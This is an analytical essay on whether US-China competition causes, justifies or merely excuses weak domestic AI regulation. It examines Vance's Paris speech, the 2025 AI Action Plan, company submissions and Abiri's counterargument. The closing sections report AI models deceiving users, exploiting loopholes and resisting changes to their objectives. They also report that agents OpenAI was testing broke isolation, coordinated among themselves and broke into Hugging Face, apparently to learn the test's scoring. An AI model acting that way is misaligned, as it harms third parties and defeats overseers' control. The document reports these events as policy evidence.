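# National-security competition as a cause of weak domestic AI regulation

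## Rivalry as a reason, a cause and an excuse for light AI rules

The United States and China compete for military, economic and technological advantage, and since about 2017 American officials and companies have treated artificial intelligence as a central part of that rivalry. Many of them make the race argument, which holds that the country must keep its domestic AI rules light or it will lose to China. Some opponents of this argument accept the rivalry but think it calls for stronger rules. Others think the rivalry is an excuse for what companies and officials wanted anyway.

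Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cited competition with China as a reason for light AI rules when he called a hearing for 8 May 2025 with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and two hardware and computing firms. The way to beat China, he said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In his opening statement, included in the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he argued that the American economy had pulled far ahead of Europe's because Congress treated the internet with a light touch in the 1990s. He wanted the same approach for AI, along with a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation".

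### Three claims about rivalry

Someone who agrees with Cruz may be accepting any of three claims. The first is that rivalry *justifies* light rules, so lawmakers ought to hold back given what China is doing. The second is that rivalry *causes* light rules, so American rules would be stricter if there were less of it. The third, which Cruz would reject but many of his critics hold, is that rivalry is a *pretext*, meaning that the people who cite it would have decided the same way without it.

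The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a standard distinction between the reasons that favour an action and the reasons that move someone to do it. For example, a government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If those members talk only about children's health, they are using it as a pretext, even though the tax may still be a good one.

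Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, as an invented case shows. Suppose a country, Norland, has a rival, Sudland, and Norland's parliament votes down a bill that would have required developers to test frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) before release.

- Testing would delay every release by eight months, Norland's best systems are only six months ahead, and Sudland would use the lead to coerce its neighbours. Norland has a strong reason to reject the bill. But the members never discuss Sudland. They vote no because the bill's sponsor has fallen out with the party leader over pensions. Here rivalry justifies the outcome, and it neither caused it nor served as anyone's excuse.
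- Now let testing take two weeks and the lead be two years, so that the bill would cost Norland almost nothing. The members are frightened of Sudland all the same, have not done the arithmetic, and vote no. Without a rival they would have passed the bill. Rivalry caused the light rules, sincerely and for a bad reason.
- Keep the two weeks and the two years, but suppose that the majority promised Norland's largest developer before the election to kill any testing bill. In the debate they speak of nothing but Sudland. Had Sudland not existed, they would have voted the same way and made speeches about jobs. Rivalry is a pretext and nothing more.

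The claims can also be true together. A decision can be defensible on its merits even if the rationale given for it is a pretext, and proving one of these does little to settle the other. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census. He had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, the Court found the decision reasonable and supported by the evidence, but sent it back because the stated rationale was contrived. Murray (2020), in *Pretext in Administrative Law*, quotes the test as "a significant mismatch" between the decision and the rationale.

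The same opinion shows how the order of events can reveal a pretext. In the passage that LexisNexis (2019) reproduces, the Court observed that the Commerce Department had gone to great lengths to obtain the request it later claimed merely to be answering. The Court also granted that an agency will typically have both stated and unstated reasons. This matters for AI, where motives are nearly always mixed. A senator may take a technology company's donations and also genuinely worry about China. To show that her China argument is a pretext, one must show that the worry made no difference to her vote, which is much harder than finding the donations.

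Rivalry with China can't be both a cause of one person's vote and a pretext for it, since a pretext by definition changes nothing. In a whole legislature it can be both, because a lobbyist who cares nothing about China can use the rivalry as a pretext and still win the vote of a senator who cares a great deal. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), allows for both possibilities among AI companies, saying that the race either puts real pressure on them or gives those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi."

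Writers on the subject often run separate claims together. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that dismantling safety oversight does not deliver the security its advocates promise, that the race story has held back regulation, and that the story survives because it serves companies and politicians. All three claims may be true, but his evidence that capabilities spread quickly between countries bears only on the first. It leaves open whether officials who cut rules were honestly mistaken. Such mistakes are common enough in security policy that nobody should infer a hidden motive from a bad argument.

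### When domestic rules count as weak

Domestic AI rules, as the term is used here, are binding duties that a government places on AI developers or users within its own territory. The definition excludes voluntary standards and company pledges, so a country could have many of both and still have almost no domestic AI rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded differently to binding and voluntary measures at the May 2025 hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. He said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", but he was milder about standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

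The weight of a binding duty depends on its scope (who has to comply), strictness (what they have to do) and enforcement (what happens if they don't). Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), was narrow in scope. It would have covered only developers whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, and its toughest requirements were limited to companies that earn $500 million or more a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A law that made release conditional on passing a test would be much stricter than these disclosure duties. For enforcement, the bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which never became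 law.

Simple counts of bills and laws miss all of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those totals don't show whether any of the 131 laws would constrain a large developer. Rules can also weaken without changing the count. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law built around notices, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says removed many of the testing requirements.

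Testing whether rivalry weakens a country's AI rules means comparing them with the rules the same country would have had with less rivalry. American rules might be weaker than Europe's, or weaker than the risks call for, even if rivalry had no effect on them. Nobody can observe the rules a country would have had, so researchers have to rely on comparisons across years and between countries.

### State rules, federal rules and export controls

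In the United States, much of the fight over how strict AI rules should be is about whether Congress or the states get to write them. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have passed AI laws of their own. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, when the statute's structure and purpose show that intent.

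How much a preemptive law weakens the rules depends on its form. "Floor" preemption sets a minimum and lets states go further. ChangeLab Solutions' *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019) gives the example of the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which states may exceed. "Ceiling" preemption stops states from exceeding the federal standard. "Vacuum" preemption bars them from legislating on a subject even where no federal law covers it. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1, came close to this. Changing one clause can change which form a bill takes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that replaced the bar with a floor. The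 original bill could have overridden stronger state laws on those subjects, which the outline would leave in force.

Trying to preempt state AI laws is also not the same as preempting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal moves against those laws over the preceding year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. These moves may still have had effects. Colorado rewrote its AI act before any court had ruled on the suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

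Not every argument for preemption rests on China. At a December 2026 panel described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA president Matt Schruers argued that complying with conflicting state requirements is costly, especially for small businesses. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. Lobbyists often combine the two arguments, so a vote for preemption is weak evidence that rivalry with China motivated it.

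The distinction between export controls and domestic rules is even more important. Export controls limit the sale of advanced chips or related technology to a rival, but leave a developer in California free to build and release what it likes. Cruz blurred this distinction in his opening statement when he listed President Biden's rule on exports of chips and model weights among the "harmful regulations". Rivalry may well lead to tighter controls on what China can buy and looser duties on what American firms can build, and these effects could cancel out if both are counted as "AI regulation".

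US administrations have combined chip export controls and domestic AI rules in different ways. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China and also imposed safety reporting duties at home. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and that same month his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A government that cites competition with China to keep domestic rules light, while licensing chip sales to Chinese buyers, is not following a simple logic of rivalry.

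### Actual rivalry, perceived rivalry and talk of rivalry

The word "rivalry" covers three things. Actual rivalry includes what the two states spend, build and steal, and how far apart their best systems are. Perceived rivalry is what lawmakers believe about all that. The third is talk of rivalry in speeches, advertisements and testimony. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) drew an early version of this distinction in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which assesses the risks of a race narrative alongside those of an actual race. *Race* is a narrower word than *rivalry*. Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race, because they see no finish line, but they describe an ongoing competition between the two countries, which is enough rivalry for the causal claim.

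A belief can explain an action even if the belief is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. In the same way, lawmakers' belief in a Chinese AI sprint could explain light American rules even if there were no sprint. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a modelling study of technology races, similarly observes that developers may cut corners on safety if they believe the race narrative, "whether real or not".

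Some evidence suggests that American lawmakers may be responding to a somewhat different contest from the one China is in. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts American talk of a race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) with China's AI+ Initiative, a national plan that never mentions general intelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. However, a published plan is limited evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing general intelligence.

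The rivalry itself, beliefs about it and talk about it could each affect lawmakers differently. If a Chinese laboratory closes the gap, a delay at home becomes more damaging, whether or not anyone in Congress has noticed. An alarming briefing can change votes directly, whether or not it is accurate. Talk can influence even a legislator who believes none of it. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand", and a senator who thought that was nonsense might still not want to face the advertisement at the next election. Better information about China would correct a mistaken briefing, but it would do little to change that senator's vote.

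The three also reinforce one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold. Arbel and Tokson suggest the same mechanism, in which each side sees the other's defensive investment as a threat. Both present this as a danger without measuring it, but if they are right, a count of speeches in one year might help predict actual rivalry a few years later.

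### Why the difference matters for scenarios

AI scenario writers describe several possible futures, usually so that a government or an organisation can test its plans against each. They distinguish these futures using scenario axes, which are uncertain factors that range between two extremes. For example, rivalry can range from calm to intense, and domestic AI rules from light to strict. Combining these two axes gives four futures, and the exercise works best if all four are plausible.

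Whether the intensity of rivalry and the strictness of AI rules can vary independently depends on which claim about rivalry is true. If rivalry strongly causes light rules, intense rivalry with strict rules is improbable, and a writer who gives that combination a quarter of a scenario grid is misleading the reader. If rivalry is mostly a pretext for light rules, its intensity is a poor guide to them. A thaw with China would then leave the rules about as light as before, and the writer would do better to ask what the large developers want and how much influence they have. The two might also move together because of a third factor, such as a president who dislikes both China and regulation. The claim that rivalry justifies light rules sets no probabilities by itself, since legislatures often pass over wise policies. It matters to a forecast only so far as lawmakers can recognise a good reason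 and act on it. The rivalry axis also needs a careful label, because if talk of China moves votes, a measure of chips and missiles will leave out what changes the law.

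## The case that competing with China requires light rules

People who make the race argument usually do so in a sentence or two. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development, because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). That leaves out several steps. Johnson and his allies have supplied most of them on other occasions, and together they make a serious argument:

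1. Leadership in AI decides which country has the most military and economic power.
2. China will not hold back if the United States does.
3. Binding rules slow down the country that adopts them.
4. Falling behind China would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

If all four are true, the United States should keep its AI rules light for as long as the contest lasts.

### The premises in detail

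The claim about power comes in a mild version and an extreme one. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the mild claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The country in second place would be poorer and have less say over standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the extreme claim at a Breitbart News event on 8 September 2026. He said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the large US defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). His version makes the race argument far stronger, because the country that falls behind can't defend itself. But it depends on a lead in AI turning into a military advantage that the other side couldn't offset, for example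 with nuclear weapons. Bessent asserted this advantage without explaining how it would arise.

Bessent also put the second premise most bluntly. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Plenty of evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up. On the day of the Breitbart event, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American frontier models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. But this doesn't establish what China would do if the United States slowed down. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that Chinese models "distill from the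 US models", which he called a polite word for stealing. To the extent that Chinese developers keep up by copying, slower progress on American frontier models would give them less to copy and would slow them too.

Bessent argues that the United States must have the lead in AI before it and China can agree to hold back together. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the United States could have useful talks with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same discussions would take place if China had the same lead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). On this view, light rules at home make a later agreement possible. The position is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how big a lead is enough, and a government that never feels far enough ahead will keep putting off the agreement.

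The third premise is the most familiar, because businesses make the same complaint about most regulation. Testing can delay a release, compliance takes money and staff, and companies that don't know which rules will apply to them may invest less. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, as saying in March 2026 that companies could not have "a framework for 50 different states and really survive". The speeches mostly leave out how large these costs are in practice and how they compare with the size of the American lead.

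The fourth premise is that losing to China would do more harm than lax rules would. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. If he is right that losing would be permanent, the argument is much stronger, because Congress can tighten a lax law after an accident the country can recover from, but it can't restore a lost lead by passing a law.

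Some simple arithmetic shows how much work the comparison does. Suppose a rule reduces the probability of a serious AI accident by *d* and increases the probability of losing to China by *r*. Let *D* be the harm of the accident and *L* the harm of losing. The rule is worth having if

*d* × *D* > *r* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing to China would be 50 times as bad as an AI accident, and that a licensing law would cut the probability of the accident by 10 percentage points but raise the probability of losing by 1 point. If the harm from the accident is set at 1, the law prevents 0.1 of expected harm and adds 0.5, so Congress should reject it despite its very large safety benefit. The race argument can therefore appeal to people who take AI accidents seriously. They can believe that AI is dangerous and that the law would make it safer, yet still oppose the law because they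 think losing would be much worse and the law would make it slightly more likely.

But the conclusion is sensitive to *r*, whose value nobody knows. If the law were a reporting duty that raised the probability of losing by 0.1 points and somehow had the same safety benefit, its expected harm would fall to 0.05 and Congress should pass it. So the argument is much stronger against rules that raise that probability a lot than against rules that raise it slightly. The inequality also treats the accident and the loss as separate events, though an accident or a theft might itself cause the United States to lose its lead. And a very large *L* is also a reason to oppose anything else that helps China even slightly, including the sale of advanced chips. Bessent accepts this in principle, and told the House committee that keeping those chips from other countries was "very important".

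### Vance's Paris speech

Vice President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's first major statement on AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He attacked both excessive regulation and authoritarian regimes. The race argument links these two subjects, but the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that Vance mostly kept them apart.

Vance announced four points at the start of his speech: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias and authoritarian censorship, and AI policy would favour workers. He spent much of the first nine minutes on the second point and gave several reasons for keeping rules light, none of which involved a rival country. He said restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology. He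 also said European privacy law had burdened small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had responded by blocking European users altogether. Finally, he argued that overregulation would deter innovators from taking the risks that a new industrial revolution requires.

Vance discussed authoritarian regimes later, under his point about bias and censorship, for less than two minutes. He said that hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, and that some regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He never named China, but his references to cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it. He proposed protecting American AI and chips from theft, closing off adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities, and persuading other countries not to buy from such regimes. These are all restrictions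 of some kind, and he didn't propose lighter domestic rules as a remedy.

Vance came closest to linking international competition with light regulation in three places. Early on, he credited America's "open regulatory environment" with encouraging its AI investment, shortly after promising to keep the country in the lead. Later he said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", which implies a contest, but he named no opponent. At the end he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones. He added that if "we" chose to hold ourselves back on AI, it would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. A listener could easily infer that the wrong hands would gain whatever the right hands gave up, but Vance didn't say so.

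R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary on Vance's speech from a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that if regulation holds back American technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the void. The Associated Press took the speech mainly as a rebuke to Europe, as Adamson and Madhani reported in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025). The AP's reading fits the text better. It is also a reason not to read too much into what Vance left out, since a speaker trying to persuade European governments to loosen their rules has good reason to talk about European rules. The speech does establish that the administration had a case against AI regulation that didn't depend on China. Bessent later used part of the same case when he told the House committee that large laboratories must not have "regulatory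 capture, because that will stop innovation".

### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, links international competition to light regulation, which Vance didn't. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compares this to the space race, and says that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to maintain global leadership. At the launch, Trump called the competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Axios (2025) summarised the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition.

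That fairly describes the section on red tape, but the plan also contains a good deal of scrutiny. It calls for evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, investment in biosecurity and stricter enforcement of export controls. Its introduction says that the government must monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Looking at who would have to act under each provision helps show how these parts fit together.

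| Provision in the plan | Who has to act | Effect on American AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revise or repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI | The White House budget office and all federal agencies | Fewer duties |
| Consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related federal money | Agencies that award the money | States have a reason to impose fewer duties |
| Review Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders | Federal officials | Some existing duties may end |
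| Buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias" | Federal purchasers | A condition for selling to the government |
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Cooperation with government testers, without a legal duty |
| Require screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Federally funded research institutions and their suppliers | None directly |
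| Enforce export controls on chips | The Commerce Department, chip makers and exporters | None on how they build or release models |

So the plan adds scrutiny without adding domestic AI rules in the sense used here. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies primarily to the government. The binding measures the plan calls for, such as DNA screening and export controls, apply to parties other than the company training the model. The plan comes closest to regulating the models themselves in its procurement condition, which concerns ideology and applies only to developers who want federal contracts.

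The scrutiny still matters. A government that tests frontier models learns things that it could later use to write rules, and the plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The section on interpretability (research into how models produce their outputs) also gives a competitive reason for some safety research. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, which makes their behaviour hard to predict and the systems difficult to use in defence. The plan therefore proposes a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The government would evidently pay for this research, and the plan doesn't propose making developers do it.

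The plan is also more cautious about limiting state laws than much of the later rhetoric. It says federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but also that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It doesn't say which laws are prudent, so a state legislator reading it in July 2025 could have concluded that a modest transparency law was safe, while a federal official could have used the same paragraph to cut that state's funding.

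### What the companies asked for

The White House invited public comments before writing the plan, and the leading American developers replied in March 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all presented American leadership in AI as a national goal, but they asked for different things.

OpenAI made the race argument most directly. It argued that burdensome state laws would benefit China, and proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. On copyright, it warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on whatever data they liked and American developers could not. It also supported export controls, which it wanted the government to use partly to spread American AI abroad.

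Google asked for federal legislation that would preempt state laws on frontier models with a single national framework. Like OpenAI, it wanted copyright law to allow training on publicly available material. It was less enthusiastic about export controls, and said that the Biden administration's recent rule on chip exports put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Google sells cloud computing around the world, so it was asking the government to loosen a rule aimed at rival countries as well as domestic rules.

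In its submission, Anthropic predicted that extremely capable AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, treated Chinese access to it as a serious danger, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. But unlike the other submissions, Anthropic's didn't ask for relief from state laws. Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the federal body that tests AI models (then the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI), tighten chip export controls, and develop stronger security standards for AI laboratories.

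The three companies focused on the same rival and largely agreed about the stakes, so they disagreed mostly about the third premise. OpenAI and Google thought that state rules would reduce the country's lead. Anthropic was more worried about losing the lead through theft and chip sales, and it thought government testing would improve security. The White House gave all three some of what they wanted. It adopted OpenAI and Google's language about burdensome state rules but did not call for preemption, and it included the testing and export enforcement that Anthropic had favoured.

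### The statements of September 2026

Until September 2026, officials had mostly been defending companies against rules the companies didn't want. The argument faced a harder test that month, when several industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down.

Johnson first responded on CNN on 13 September. He said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because "China will overlap us", and proposed instead that the companies' leaders meet lawmakers to work out the right balance, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to.

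Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, summarised the CNN interview as a warning that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. Johnson's remark about China was narrower and concerned a moratorium. A moratorium stops work altogether, so it's easy to see how a country would lose its lead by adopting one. It's much less obvious that a duty to report accidents would have that effect. The race argument is strongest against a pause that only one country observes, but its proponents often treat it as equally strong when they're discussing much milder measures.

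The suggestion that companies should slow down by themselves also has a problem. If a slower America loses its edge to China, it does so whether Congress or the companies decided to slow down, so someone who believed the extreme version of the first premise should be alarmed by voluntary slowdowns too. One can defend Johnson by saying that companies know more about the risks and can speed up again more quickly than Congress can repeal a law. But that is an argument about who should decide, and the threat from China does little to support it.

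Bessent's warnings on 8 September seem to have been aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, so they were more about construction than safety rules. But on 16 September he said that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China in talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). By November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange wouldn't oblige either country to test. Still, it's hard to argue that pre-release testing is too burdensome to do at home while treating it as valuable enough to discuss with one's main rival, and Bessent hasn't claimed that it is too burdensome. He told the House committee that the administration wanted innovation and safeguards together, at what he called "the optimal growth rate".

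Trump took a firmer line. When he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House in September, they agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump nevertheless said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In late August he had applied the same argument to infrastructure, warning that the public backlash against data centres could give China the upper hand.

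### No new rules, or one light national standard

Officials and lobbyists cite competition with China to support two policies. The stronger one is to have no new binding rules on AI developers, from either the states or Congress. The more moderate one is to have a single light national standard in place of separate state laws.

Few people explicitly defend the strong version. Trump's reluctance about guardrails in September 2026 comes close, and so does Johnson's claim that companies can regulate themselves. Some of its support comes from people who describe themselves as moderates. When congressional Republicans tried again in November 2025 to block state AI laws, supporters said a moratorium was needed to keep pace with China. But Congress had no federal standard ready to replace the state laws, and Republican leaders had shown little interest in passing major new guardrails, as Lima-Strong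 reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). Blocking state rules without ever passing the promised national standard has the same result as opposing all new rules.

More people openly support the moderate version. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* describes a March 2026 speech in which Johnson called for "a single national framework" that would protect children and avoid a patchwork of state laws without burdening the market with red tape. Days earlier, Trump had released a framework that included protections for children who use AI, but Congress would have had to turn it into law. Both men therefore held the moderate position in the spring and sounded closer to the strong one in September. They may not have changed their minds, since they could consistently want a light national law eventually and reject emergency measures now. But a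 company trying to predict federal policy would have learned little from either speech.

Nathan Leamer directs Build American AI, a group linked to the industry-funded political committee Leading the Future. He argued in Semafor's *Debatable* that about 1,200 state AI proposals and laws would hand leadership to China, and that start-ups needed one clear national standard. His count combines bills with enacted laws. A single national law would solve the problem of differing state rules whether it was strict or light. Anyone who wants a light one has to show that strict rules would themselves make the country lose its lead.

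Some Republicans accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that she wanted a national standard that would let AI reach its full civilian potential, but one that states could exceed. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, responded to Johnson's CNN interview by calling for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race."

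## The case that national security requires stronger rules

Kremer wants both guardrails and an American victory, but guardrails could be compatible with victory without contributing to it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the stronger claim that rules are part of what keeps a country secure. He accepts that AI creates national security problems and doesn't dwell on whether there is really an arms race.

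### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri uses the term Regulation Sacrifice for the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that believes this should win first and regulate afterwards. Few American officials have made such a sweeping claim, and both the Action Plan and Bessent left room for safeguards. Refuting it therefore doesn't refute the more modest view that some particular rule slows development more than its safety benefits justify.

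According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold. First, a temporary speedup from deregulation must produce a lasting lead. Second, rules must slow development enough for deregulation to matter. He calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it assumes that rules create a lot of drag. Third, reaching the frontier first must add more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

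Abiri's most direct evidence is against the idea of a lasting lead. He cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models up to February 2025, and explains that capabilities spread because developers publish much of their work, researchers change jobs, models leak, and any given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. He argues about the burden of rules mainly by analogy with industries such as banking, cars and medicines.

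But a short lead would be enough if it were decisive. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. So most of his case depends on the assumption about security. The spread of capabilities does count against Bessent's claim that losing would be permanent, since if America fell behind, it could catch up in the same ways that China has.

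### The near, medium and long term

Abiri tests the security assumption using a timetable from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony. It covers roughly the next year, one to three years ahead, and everything after that.

For the coming year, Abiri concentrates on disinformation. He discusses labels that record an image's origin and edits, duties on platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank content, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that deregulation would remove all of these and so help foreign propagandists. He has good evidence that the problem is real. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down, and the US Justice Department has described a Russian intelligence operation that used a language model to create fictitious accounts.

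His evidence that the remedies would work is weaker. He says that labelling can help automated systems detect fakes with over 95% accuracy, but the figure comes from OpenAI's report on a classifier for images made by its own generator. A Russian unit running its own model has no reason to label anything. The remedies also mostly burden social media platforms and would hardly slow frontier model training, so even someone committed to the race argument could accept them.

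Abiri's main worry for the medium term is biological weapons. He cites a RAND Corporation report for the claim that language models lower the knowledge barrier by supplying protocols and helping with problems at each step. The rest of his evidence is largely expert forecasts. He asserts that screening DNA orders, evaluating models and holding developers liable can't work in a deregulatory climate. The Action Plan is a partial counterexample, because it called for both lighter AI rules and DNA screening.

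The spread of capabilities is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If Chinese developers can match American models within months, an American law that keeps a dangerous capability off the market delays its arrival by only those months, unless China does something similar. The problem is worst for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Abiri grants that countries acting alone are likely to fail against risks that cross borders. This part of his article is therefore a better argument for an international agreement than for a domestic law.

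For the long term, Abiri considers three arguments for racing to build artificial general intelligence. The first is that democracies should get there first in order to build in good values. He replies that a system without safeguards would soon spread to other countries anyway. The second is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. He replies that researchers already struggle to fix models they have full access to. The third is that early movers gain compounding advantages, while safety discoveries help everyone. He replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them.

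He relies most on assertion in this part. He writes that Llama-3's weights leaked within days and that an "Orca-2025 incident" showed how models escape containment. The sources he cites instead describe the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model and a cheap way to strip the safety training from Llama 2. He also uses *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which competition between the United States and China erodes safety. It illustrates how that might happen, but it can't confirm that racing has this effect because its writers chose the events.

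His historical examples are real, but they come from easier circumstances. In 1975 biologists agreed at the Asilomar conference on how to contain experiments with recombinant DNA, and research continued for decades without a documented public health incident. Those biologists faced no threat from a rival power. The Chemical Weapons Convention did involve rival powers, but it bound them jointly. Neither example is much evidence about a country that regulates alone while competing with a rival.

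Abiri cites some experiments on AI itself, in which models deceived their users, exploited loopholes in their tasks or resisted changes to their objectives. These results make it more plausible that a powerful system could escape control, but they are little help in estimating how likely that is.

### When laboratories' own agents broke in

In the summer of 2026, two American laboratories supplied better evidence that a developer can itself be a security risk. Between 11 and 13 July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

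In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined what had happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

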